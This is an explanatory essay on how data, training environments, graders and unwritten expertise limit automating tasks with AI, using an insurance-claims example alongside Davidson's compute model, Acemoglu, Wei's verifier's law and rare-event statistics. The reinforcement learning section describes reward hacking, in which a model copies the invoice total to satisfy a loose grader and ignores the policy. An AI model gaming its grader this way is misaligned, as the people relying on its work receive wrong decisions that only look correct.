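# Training data, feedback environments and tacit knowledge as limits on automating tasks with AI

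## The compute threshold and what it leaves out

Most AI systems in use today learn their tasks through training, in which a program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs resemble the examples it receives or earn high scores. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, called compute. Bigger training runs have fairly regularly produced more capable models, so many forecasters predict automation by estimating how much compute an AI would need to do a given kind of work and when someone will be able to pay for that much. But a model also needs something to learn from, which may include records of the work, a place to practise, some way of telling a good attempt from a bad one, and knowledge that workers have never written down. Forecasters disagree about how tightly those needs limit automation and how far extra compute can make up for them.

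### The threshold assumption

The rule behind compute-based forecasts is short. Give every task i in the economy a number θᵢ, its threshold. AI can automate task i once

C ≥ θᵢ

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Effective compute means training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles although nobody has bought another chip. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation, counted at the efficiency of some fixed year. C rises over time and AI takes over tasks in the order of their thresholds.

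Tom Davidson (2023), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, based an economic forecast on this rule in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, a period he calls takeoff. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis but not his grip on the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The automated share of the economy's cognitive work is then the total weight of all tasks with θᵢ at or below C.

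Davidson's best guess is that the 20% mark is at 10³² FLOP and the 100% mark is at 10³⁶, a 10,000-fold gap, assuming the efficiency of 2020's algorithms. He thinks any gap from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold is plausible. Such a wide range is fair, because the estimate rests on arguments like the following two, which don't measure what it takes to automate an actual job. One starts from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough to close the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. For the other, he starts from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans and, "extrapolating heroically" in his words, gets a gap of about 100-fold.

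Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* sets the thresholds in between with a formula, in which the size of the gap determines the entire curve. Each further tenfold increase in compute unlocks more tasks than the last, and the stretch from about 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many tenfold increases as the stretch from 20% to 100%. Davidson suspected that the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one. He chose the shorter version because the longer one would, in some scenarios, have implied that the AI of the time could already do far more than 1% of the world's cognitive work, which was inconsistent with AI revenues.

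The last step is to estimate how fast C grows. C is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest run, so their growth rates add. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would increase C roughly threefold a year, closing the gap in about eight years. Including AI's acceleration of AI research shortens that to about five years, and sampling over his uncertainty about all the inputs gives a median near three. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later rerun of the model, makes two main changes. It raises the growth rate from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, and it adds estimates of the small fraction of R&D tasks that current AI can already automate. Together these changes move full automation to around 2030. The growth rate alone makes a large difference, since a 10,000-fold gap takes ten years to cross at 2.5-fold a year and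 under four at 12-fold.

### What Davidson left out

Davidson lists among the framework's limitations that it models software and compute as inputs to AI development, "but not data/environments". He writes that takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if this input takes a long time to increase, or faster if it increases quickly. He outlines a possible fix, a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross with either better data and environments or more compute, and warns that the supply of high-quality data has not been doubling every one to three years. His personal estimates lengthen takeoff by about 30% to account for slow deployment, the time workers need to change jobs, and tasks such as gathering data. This adjustment is a rough judgment, and he does not say how much of it is for data.

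Davidson's milestones are about AI that could readily do a task. He uses "readily" to mean that firms would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could do the task only after people had spent years restructuring the work and preparing suitable inputs does not qualify.

A year is enough time to connect a model to a database, but not if the firm must first collect several years of outcomes. In that case the task, by definition, gets a higher threshold, at which a more capable model needs less preparation. The inputs that seem to be missing from the framework are therefore implicit in θᵢ. In a shorter post with almost the same title, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson lists reasons why some tasks are easier for AI than others, including plentiful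 training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and little need to transfer skills from simulation to the real world.

The model treats θᵢ as a constant, but if an insurer opens its archive to a developer, the threshold for handling its claims may drop a long way without any change in C. Davidson concedes a related point in the full report, which is that once AI has automated one task, firms standardise the work around it, making the next task easier to automate. He left this out because it would have complicated the model and his uncertainty about the thresholds was already so large. That is reasonable for a first model, but θᵢ is really a function of what else is available, and a few later models write it that way.

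### Four inputs, and a claims handler

A customer tells a home insurer that a burst pipe has ruined the kitchen. The claims handler reads the policy, looks at the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and decides whether the pipe burst or had been leaking for months, since many policies cover bursts but exclude slow leaks. She sets money aside for the claim, perhaps sends an inspector, and then pays, negotiates or refuses.

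*Domain data* are records of the work. A domain, such as home insurance claims, is a family of tasks that share tools, records and standards of success. The data for this domain would come from the insurer's closed files, which contain photographs, letters, the decision and the sum paid. A file that shows step by step how a person did the task is a demonstration, which a model can imitate. Many files are not demonstrations because they record the payment but leave out the phone call that settled it.

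An *environment* is the simulated or real setting in which a model acts during training. For insurance claims, it might be a copy of the insurer's software with invented customers, where the model can open a file, order an inspection, write to the customer and get a believable reply without sending anyone money.

A *grader* is whatever scores an attempt. A few lines of code can check that the model subtracted the customer's excess correctly. Checking whether the policy covered the leak is harder. The developer could compare the model's decision with the one in the closed file, ask a senior handler to read it, or have a second model mark it against a rubric. But the closed file may record a mistake, and a complaint or a fraud may emerge only long after payment.

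The last input is *access to tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people use in their work but have not put into words, or cannot. An experienced handler glances at an invoice, feels that something is off and rings the plumber, but she may struggle to explain why. Getting at this knowledge means sitting beside her, asking her to think aloud, or having her correct a model's drafts. The input is defined as access because an insurer can employ people who have the knowledge and still have no way of passing it to a machine.

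*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* similarly objects that Davidson's formula for effective compute has no term for data quality. The review also counts the lack of recorded expert-level knowledge among the structural obstacles to automation.

### One round of reinforcement learning

The environment and the grader matter because of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The model usually arrives with a good deal of general knowledge, having already learned to predict text. In one common version of RL, a round on the burst pipe goes like this:

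1. The training program loads the claim into the environment and hands it to the model.
2. The model works the claim several times over, say eight. Each complete attempt, from opening the file to the final decision, is a rollout. The model chooses its words and actions partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. The grader scores each rollout, here with 1 for a correct settlement and 0 for anything else. Suppose three succeed.
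4. The program subtracts the average score, 0.375, from each result. The successes come out at +0.625 and the failures at −0.375.
5. The program nudges the model's internal numbers so that the actions in the successful rollouts become more probable and those in the failures less so, in proportion to these differences. Then it loads the next claim.

If all eight rollouts fail, every difference in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim. More compute can help by allowing more attempts, but only if the model has some chance of succeeding. A model that settles this sort of claim correctly once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 rollouts and a 95% chance in 3,000.

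All of this depends on the grader identifying successes correctly. Suppose it checks only that the payment is within 10% of the sum in the closed file. The model may then learn to copy the total from the plumber's invoice, which usually scores well, and ignore the policy. This is reward hacking, scoring well with the grader without doing the intended task, and further training would only reinforce it.

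### Older versions of the problem

These worries predate language models. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules engineers had gathered in long interviews with specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing bacterial infections, used several hundred such rules. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called extracting the rules the bottleneck, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the standard name for the problem. Experts were expensive and often could not explain what they were doing. Machine learning offered a way around this, since a program could learn from an expert's decisions without anyone stating the rules, but it needed a record of those decisions and a way to score its own. *What Can Machine Learning Do?*, a 2017 paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, set out criteria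 for tasks suited to machine learning. These included well-defined inputs and outputs, large digital data sets pairing the two, clear feedback with definable goals, tolerance for error, and a subject that does not change quickly. The paper also excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning drawing on varied background knowledge, but language models have since gone well beyond that limit. The criteria still in dispute are those on data and feedback.

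### Impossible, expensive or late

People who say that data or feedback will hold back automation can mean very different things, such as a delay of some years or sectors that are immune to automation, and they switch between these meanings. The review of Davidson's report includes both in a single sentence, warning that problems with data may set timelines back by years "and/or leave many sectors functionally immune to automation".

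The strongest version is the impossibility claim that, without the input, no amount of compute is enough and θᵢ is infinite. This is clearly true for some facts. If an insurer has an unwritten habit of never contesting small claims from one broker, and the habit has left no trace in anything the model sees, no amount of compute will recover it. But the impossibility claim is fragile, because a colleague could supply the fact in a sentence. To extend it from single facts to whole occupations, one would have to show that the missing knowledge is essential, that it is absent from anything the model sees, and that nobody will supply it.

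The price claim is that compute can substitute for the input, but that this is expensive. A much larger model might settle burst-pipe insurance claims without training on any closed claim files, because it has learned enough about plumbing, contracts and padded invoices from other data. On this claim, θᵢ is finite and falls as the input grows. If lacking the files raises θᵢ a hundredfold, then at the growth rates above, compute takes about five more years to reach it at 2.5-fold a year and under two at 12-fold. The same shortage of data therefore looks serious in one forecast and minor in the other. Davidson's "FLOP-data gap" is a version of this claim.

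The delay claim is that the input will arrive, but the task can't be automated until both the input and the compute are available. Suppose an insurer needs three years to put its archive in order and the compute will be ready in two. If the insurer starts now, the archive delays automation by one year. If it starts only when the compute is ready, the delay is three years, and a larger training run would not speed up the filing. Davidson's allowance for gathering data is a delay of this kind.

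Forecasters sometimes rule out the impossibility claim by assumption. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, for example, presents a later economic model of automation in which any task ultimately becomes automatable once enough compute and innovations accumulate. Experiments can provide some evidence instead. Researchers can hold the insurer's data fixed, train larger and larger models, and see whether their scores on its insurance claims keep rising or level off below a competent handler's. A steady rise would support the price claim, and its slope would give an idea of the price. A plateau would be harder to interpret, since a still larger model might score higher. Neither result would show how soon insurers will get their archives in order. Evidence on that has to come from the insurers.

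## Theories of which tasks can be learned from data and feedback

### Rules that nobody can state

The classic argument that some skills lie beyond machines goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for instance, but usually can't explain how. The economist David Autor applied this idea to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers write conventional programs as explicit rules, so they can't program a task whose rules nobody can state.

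Autor used the argument to explain why computers had reduced the share of middle-wage jobs. Bookkeepers, clerks and many factory workers follow procedures that a programmer can copy, and their share of employment shrank. The share of managers and professionals grew, as did the share of cleaners, cooks and carers, because nobody can reduce a lawyer's judgement or a cleaner's way around a cluttered room to rules. This is decent evidence for the argument, but only as it applies to computers that people programmed by hand, and other factors, such as imports, also reduced employment in the same jobs.

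Machine learning uses examples, such as photographs labelled with names, so no one has to state the rules. Polanyi described something similar in people. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and a witness who could not describe a face could still assemble a reasonable likeness by choosing among them. Polanyi rightly maintained that the witness had still known more than she could tell before she saw the pictures, but for automation it matters more that she could pass on her knowledge by choosing among examples.

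Autor knew that programs might learn tacit skills from examples, but doubted that this approach would get very far. People recognise a chair partly by working out whether it is meant for sitting on, and he suspected that a program trained on pictures of chairs would miss this. Image recognition has since improved far more than his doubts would suggest, and language models write grammatical English although linguists have never written down all of its rules. So Polanyi's observation does not establish that tacit skills cannot be automated.

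A model still needs examples, even if it doesn't need explanations. To learn to spot padded invoices as a claims handler does, it needs a large number of invoices and a record of which ones she queried.

### Why the knowledge is tacit

Whether anyone can collect such examples depends on why the knowledge has stayed unspoken. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill that people can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language.

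Relational knowledge stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, as Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He first came across the subject in the 1970s, when he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They had to spend time with people who already knew how, which made the skill look mysterious, but he later concluded that a lot of it was relational. So if recruits can learn a job only by sitting next to an experienced worker, a forecaster can infer little from this about whether a machine could learn it from records. The worker may just know a lot of small facts that nobody has asked her for. Recordings of calls, chats and screens can capture these facts one at a time, as people happen to mention or use them, but not secrets that people take care to keep off the record.

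Collins thinks somatic knowledge is explicable in principle, but a recording has to measure the right things to capture it. A video shows the angle of a plumber's wrench but not how hard he pushes. Measuring the force would take sensors on the tool or his hand. Even with that data, a robot with different joints would still have to practise. These problems matter little for a claims handler's work, which uses hardly any somatic knowledge.

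Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps leads there from present science, though he allows that some genius may find a way. In his example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but they can't judge how far a finished loaf may fall short of perfect. In a martial art, hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would end the fight, but it would not be a right move, because the group decides what counts as one. The claims handler makes the same sort of judgement when she lets a plumber round up his hours. These are all judgements about what is good enough, and a grader has to supply them.

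Recordings can capture more collective knowledge than the line Collins draws suggests. Language is collective knowledge, for example, and language models have learned its rules from recorded text without anyone making them explicit. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), a philosophical critique, argues that Collins ties "explicit" to "explainable" and so blurs the difference between a process in the world and people's knowledge of that process. The difference matters for automation because an insurer only needs a model whose decisions match a trade's standards, even if no sociologist ever explains how the trade arrives at them.

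However, recordings of collective knowledge go out of date when standards change, so people have to keep collecting new data. If an insurer gets stricter about padded invoices after a wet winter brings many claims, for example, its handlers will learn the new standard from each other within a few weeks. A model trained on last year's files will keep applying the old standard until someone gives it newer files.

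Collins also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, so sorting whole occupations by whether recordings can capture them would be a mistake. The handler's suspicion about an invoice may rest partly on a fact about this plumber, which she could state in a sentence, and partly on a sense of what people in the trade regard as fair.

### Tasks without a measure of success

Even a model trained on an insurer's perfect records of what its handlers did would copy their mistakes. To do better than the handlers, it needs data on how their decisions turned out. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024 and published in 2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu bases his distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks on this point. An easy-to-learn task, such as boiling an egg, has a reliable, observable measure of success and a fairly simple link between actions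 and outcomes. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, the right decision depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of the outcome. Acemoglu expects AI to learn hard tasks mainly by imitating people, which would keep it close to their average performance.

The distinction enters his economic forecast through a simple formula:

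productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect just under 5% of the economy's tasks, with an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks. Multiplying these figures gives his upper estimate of a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. But the evidence on savings comes from early experiments on tasks that he regards as easy to learn. When he allows for smaller savings on hard tasks, the estimate falls below 0.53%. For example, if a quarter of the affected tasks are hard, and AI saves only a fifth as much on those as on the easy ones, the average saving and the productivity gain both fall by a fifth.

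Acemoglu's critics have mostly attacked parts of his calculation other than the adjustment for hard tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), kept his formula but interpreted the evidence on its inputs differently. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times his. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* (2024), objected that the estimate leaves out new tasks and further improvements in work that machines already do. These disagreements are far bigger than the adjustment for hard tasks, so even if Acemoglu is right about which tasks are hard to learn, that distinction explains little of why his forecast is so low.

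It could still be right about which tasks AI will do badly. Its weak point is the idea that imitation keeps a model near the human average. Suppose three claims handlers each decide 80% of claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model trained on many handlers' decisions can learn something close to the majority view, and so outperform a typical handler without seeing any outcomes. This works only for mistakes that differ between handlers. If the whole office misreads a clause in the policy, the model will misread it too. The insurer might train the model only on its best handlers' files, but it can't identify those handlers without some measure of success, and hard tasks lack one.

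The lack of an objective measure is also not always permanent. An insurer could send an inspector back to a sample of kitchens after six months to check whether the pipes had really burst or had been leaking all along. Some outcomes are too rare or too slow for this, but in other cases the measure is missing only because nobody has paid for it.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), replaces the two classes with a sliding scale. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks are the other way round, and Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify a solution, and that AI will eventually solve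 every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify. Two parts of the burst-pipe claim fare very differently on them:

| Wei's condition | Subtracting the customer's excess | Deciding whether the policy covers the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Handlers disagree about borderline leaks |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | An inspection takes days |
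| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only as many as there are inspectors |
| The score closely tracks real quality | Yes | The closed file may preserve a mistake |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by the size of the error | Hardly, since the leak is covered or it isn't |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns the most when it can take many training steps with plenty of information in each. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. A computer can immediately check any proposed arrangement and rank it by size, so the system can try huge numbers of them.

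Developers can also make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for code. An insurer could create a similar key by having senior handlers agree on the right decision for 2,000 old claims, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes a claim. If the model then attempts each claim 64 times, a program can compare all 128,000 decisions with the key almost instantly, whereas grading them by hand at the same speed would take over 21,000 hours. The insurer can also reuse the key for the next model.

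But an answer key covers only the claims in it. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes this case from problems that come with their own test, such as a coding task with test cases. A model can check its own attempts at such a problem even when nobody has solved it before. AlphaEvolve works this way, and Wei points out that it only has to solve the one problem it is given. A claims model with an answer key has to learn something from the 2,000 old claims that also holds for new ones, which have no key. Easy verification is therefore a weaker reason to expect success on insurance claims than on the hexagon problem.

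Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he acknowledges that benchmarks failing his first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured progress where verification is easy, so this evidence can't show how much slower progress is elsewhere. The law's restriction to solvable tasks also protects it from refutation, because one can always say that a task AI hasn't solved isn't solvable. The word "proportional" is too exact, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity.

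The law also does not cover tasks that are hard to verify but have plenty of examples. Language models learned to write passable condolence letters by imitation, without a grader to score them. Wei's expectation that AI will be much better at verifiable tasks than at others is plausible, but it does not imply that AI cannot learn the others.

A model can also fail to learn a task whose solutions are easy to verify. Suppose the task is to factor a thousand-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors instantly and without error by multiplying them, but a model that guesses will never find the right pair, so it never receives a reward to learn from. This task fails Wei's fifth condition, that solutions can be ranked, because a wrong pair gets no credit for being close. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to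 get a graded score, but here every attempt would fail, so the average would stay at zero.

### What more attempts can buy

Let p be the probability that a single rollout succeeds. The probability that n rollouts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 64 rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73% if each has a success probability, p, of 2%, but only 0.6% if p is 0.01%. Reaching 73% at the lower p takes about 12,900 rollouts, or 200 times as many. On average, the first success takes 1/p attempts, so the average cost of getting a success to learn from is proportional to 1/p. If a rollout costs a dollar, one pass through 5,000 training claims with a 73% chance of success on each costs $320,000 when p is 2% and about $65 million when p is 0.01%.

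This gives a rough way to convert between data and compute. Suppose that a model with no access to the insurer's files settles difficult claims correctly 0.01% of the time, and that training on a few hundred demonstrations would raise this to 2%. The demonstrations then reduce the number of rollouts needed by a factor of 200, and a developer who can't get them can run the extra rollouts instead. If rollouts accounted for all the compute used in training, the developer would need 200 times as much. Compute would take nearly six years to grow that much at the slower of the two growth rates in the first section, 2.5-fold a year, and a little over two years at 12-fold. The actual increase needed is probably smaller, because each success makes further successes more likely, on similar claims as well as the same one, so most of the extra rollouts come at the beginning. A larger model may also start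 with a higher p.

Longer tasks need many more rollouts. If a claim takes 20 steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole claim about 1.2% of the time. With 40 steps this falls to 0.013%, so doubling the length of the task raises the number of rollouts needed almost ninetyfold. Grading each step separately would solve this, because a model that gets four out of five steps right has plenty to learn from. Kim likewise notes that one can often verify parts of a problem. But somebody has to know what a good step looks like in order to grade it, and a claims handler may never have put that knowledge into words.

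All of this assumes a grader. Without one, a batch of 12,900 rollouts at p = 0.01% will still contain one or two correct settlements on average, but the training program cannot identify them. A settlement picked at random is correct with probability 0.01%, however many rollouts the developer runs.

An inaccurate grader can be almost as bad. Suppose it accepts every correct settlement and 1% of the wrong ones. At p = 2%, about two-thirds of the settlements it accepts are correct. At p = 0.01%, only about one in a hundred is, and training would mostly reinforce errors. Extra rollouts do not help, since they add good and bad settlements in the same proportion. To get back to two-thirds, the developer would need a grader that accepts no more than about one in 20,000 wrong settlements, which would be hard for a senior handler or a model marking against a rubric to achieve.

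## Statistics and experiments on rare events and slow outcomes

A grader can score a decision only once somebody knows how it turned out. That may take a few weeks for a burst pipe, but years for a decision to shore up a sinking house. Some of the events an insurer worries about most, such as a ring of plumbers staging leaks, are so rare that a claims handler may never recognise one in an entire career. People also find it hard to learn under these conditions, and psychologists were studying why long before language models existed.

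### When people learn from experience

Gary Klein studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes of confident professionals. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Hardly any firefighters have practice with fires in skyscrapers whose steel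 frames have lost their heat shielding.

A machine has no advantage over a person if the cues don't exist, but it may have one if they exist and are rare, because it can learn from the patients of every nurse in the country.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished environments by the quality of their feedback, as the education blog Learning Spy explains in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). A *kind* environment gives people accurate and reliable feedback, as when a meteorologist forecasts rain and then sees whether it falls. In a *wicked* environment, the feedback is missing or biased. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his own predictions.

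Insurance claims can give misleading feedback. If a handler wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the file closes without a complaint and looks like a success. A model that learns from such files will copy the mistake, no matter how many files it has.

Most workers do both kind and wicked tasks, so they are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good at checking the money a firm is owed but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

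A model that imitates an expert can avoid some of the expert's mistakes. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The models almost always beat the clinicians they copied, because they applied each clinician's own rules consistently. This is more evidence against Acemoglu's idea that imitation keeps AI close to average human performance. But it doesn't solve the problem with rare events, because a model can't use cues that the clinician it copies never learned.

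### How many cases a rare event takes

Suppose an insurer wants to show that its claims model makes some ruinous mistake no more than once in 10,000 claims. At a true rate of p, the chance of no mistakes in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ, and for 95% confidence this must be at most 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

It therefore has to check about 30,000 claims and find no such mistake. If it finds one, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

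Learning to recognise a rare event usually takes many examples. If the event occurs in a proportion p of cases, collecting 100 examples takes about 100/p cases. For instance, if one insurance claim in 10,000 involves a staged leak, it takes about a million claims. A handler who settles 1,000 claims a year would see about four staged leaks in a 40-year career, and might not notice them. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year would have 100 examples within five years, if somebody identifies them.

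The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 self-driving cars would have to cover that distance without a single death to show that they are no more dangerous than people, which would take 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Less serious events take far fewer miles:

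| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Event-free miles needed to show a rate no higher (3/p) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles that yield 100 events at the human rate (100/p) | 9.2 billion | 130 million | 53 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

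The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would require 215 billion miles. It takes longer to show whether a machine or a human is better when their performance is closer.

Except for the row of 100 events, these figures concern proving that a car is safe, though they are sometimes read as limits on how well a machine can drive. A car could be safer than people long before anyone could demonstrate it, since it can learn to brake in time from ordinary traffic and near misses. The time needed to demonstrate it also depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, and fleets can grow if someone pays for them. So rarity mostly supports the price claim, at least where cases can run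 in parallel and people record what happened.

### Eight rounds in forty years

Slow outcomes pose a different problem because they limit how often the insurer can use results to improve its methods. Suppose it pays to stabilise the foundations of a house and needs five years to find out whether the cracks return. If it waits for each result before changing the method, it can complete only eight rounds in forty years.

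Working on 100,000 houses at once would give the insurer a very exact success rate for each method. It would also let the insurer compare hundreds of methods in the same round, which is very useful if one of them happens to be good. But it would not add a ninth round, because the insurer can't build on a result that has not arrived. Starting a new batch of houses every month would not help either. After the first five years, results would arrive monthly, but any change based on one of them would take five more years to test.

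If each revision removed a tenth of the remaining mistakes, eight revisions would leave 43% of the original mistakes. An insurer that saw outcomes after a month could make 480 revisions in the same forty years, leaving practically no mistakes. More training compute would not narrow this gap, because the insurer would still have to wait to see how the foundations hold up. It could instead grade the work on whether new cracks appear in the first winter, but then it would be training on less accurate grades.

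People also have to wait for slow outcomes. A surveyor with forty years of experience has had only eight consecutive rounds, so if automation means doing the job as well as she does, slow outcomes may matter less than they seem to. They matter more for forecasts that expect AI to go well beyond human performance soon after matching it.

### A weather model without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict rare events by extrapolating from common ones, without having seen examples of the rare ones. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team created gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that predicts the global atmosphere a few hours ahead and can repeat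 the step to forecast several days.

The full training set covered the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. A second version left out every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of five classes. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the team made a control set by deleting a quarter of the samples at random while keeping the strong storms. Two more sets left out the strong storms of only the North Atlantic or only the Western Pacific. The team trained five models on each set, starting from different random numbers, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

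The full-data and random-control models forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate them. The models trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day as it reached Category 5 in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full-data and control models took its pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none took its pressure below 980 hectopascals within five days. Their training data also included many equally low pressures outside the tropics, but these examples did not help. Storms there work differently, with a looser link between pressure and wind.

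All the versions scored about equally well on ordinary weather, and the models trained without strong storms predicted the cyclones' *tracks* about as well as those trained on the full data. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. An insurer might have the same problem with a model trained on thousands of leaks but no collapsed houses.

The models did transfer some knowledge between ocean basins. Those trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast intensification there when their training data included strong Pacific storms, and the reverse was also true. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full data. In a later article on the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that other AI weather models can similarly forecast extreme rainfall that is new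 to one region but familiar from another. So the training data need not include such an event in the forecast region, as long as it includes the same mechanism elsewhere. In insurance, this would favour developers who can pool files from many companies.

The experiment varied the data and kept the model the same, so it is evidence that the missing examples matter, but it does not show whether a much larger model or more compute could make up for them. The team expects similar results for other AI weather models because they learn in much the same way, but did not retrain any. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) offers some support from a case that was not set up as an experiment. It found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse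 on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

More recent models do well on severe storms that resemble ones in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicts intensity better than specialised regional models do. These results are consistent with the experiment, because the strong storms had not been removed from the training data. They suggest that collecting the right examples solves much of the problem. Where no examples exist, developers may be able to simulate them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this in *Gray Swan Factory* by nudging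 a simulated version of a real hurricane onto a more dangerous path.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can get fast feedback on a model's forecasts of elections, prices and court rulings because many past outcomes are already known. They pick a date in the past, show the model only what people could have read by then, and ask what will happen next. Scoring the answer against what did happen takes seconds, even if the question originally took three months to resolve.

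Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question they drew a random date while betting was open and gave a model of 14 billion parameters (a small one by current standards) news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score,

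R = −(q − y)²

where q is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. On average the model earns most by stating the true probability, so this grader works even though no single outcome can show that "80%" was right.

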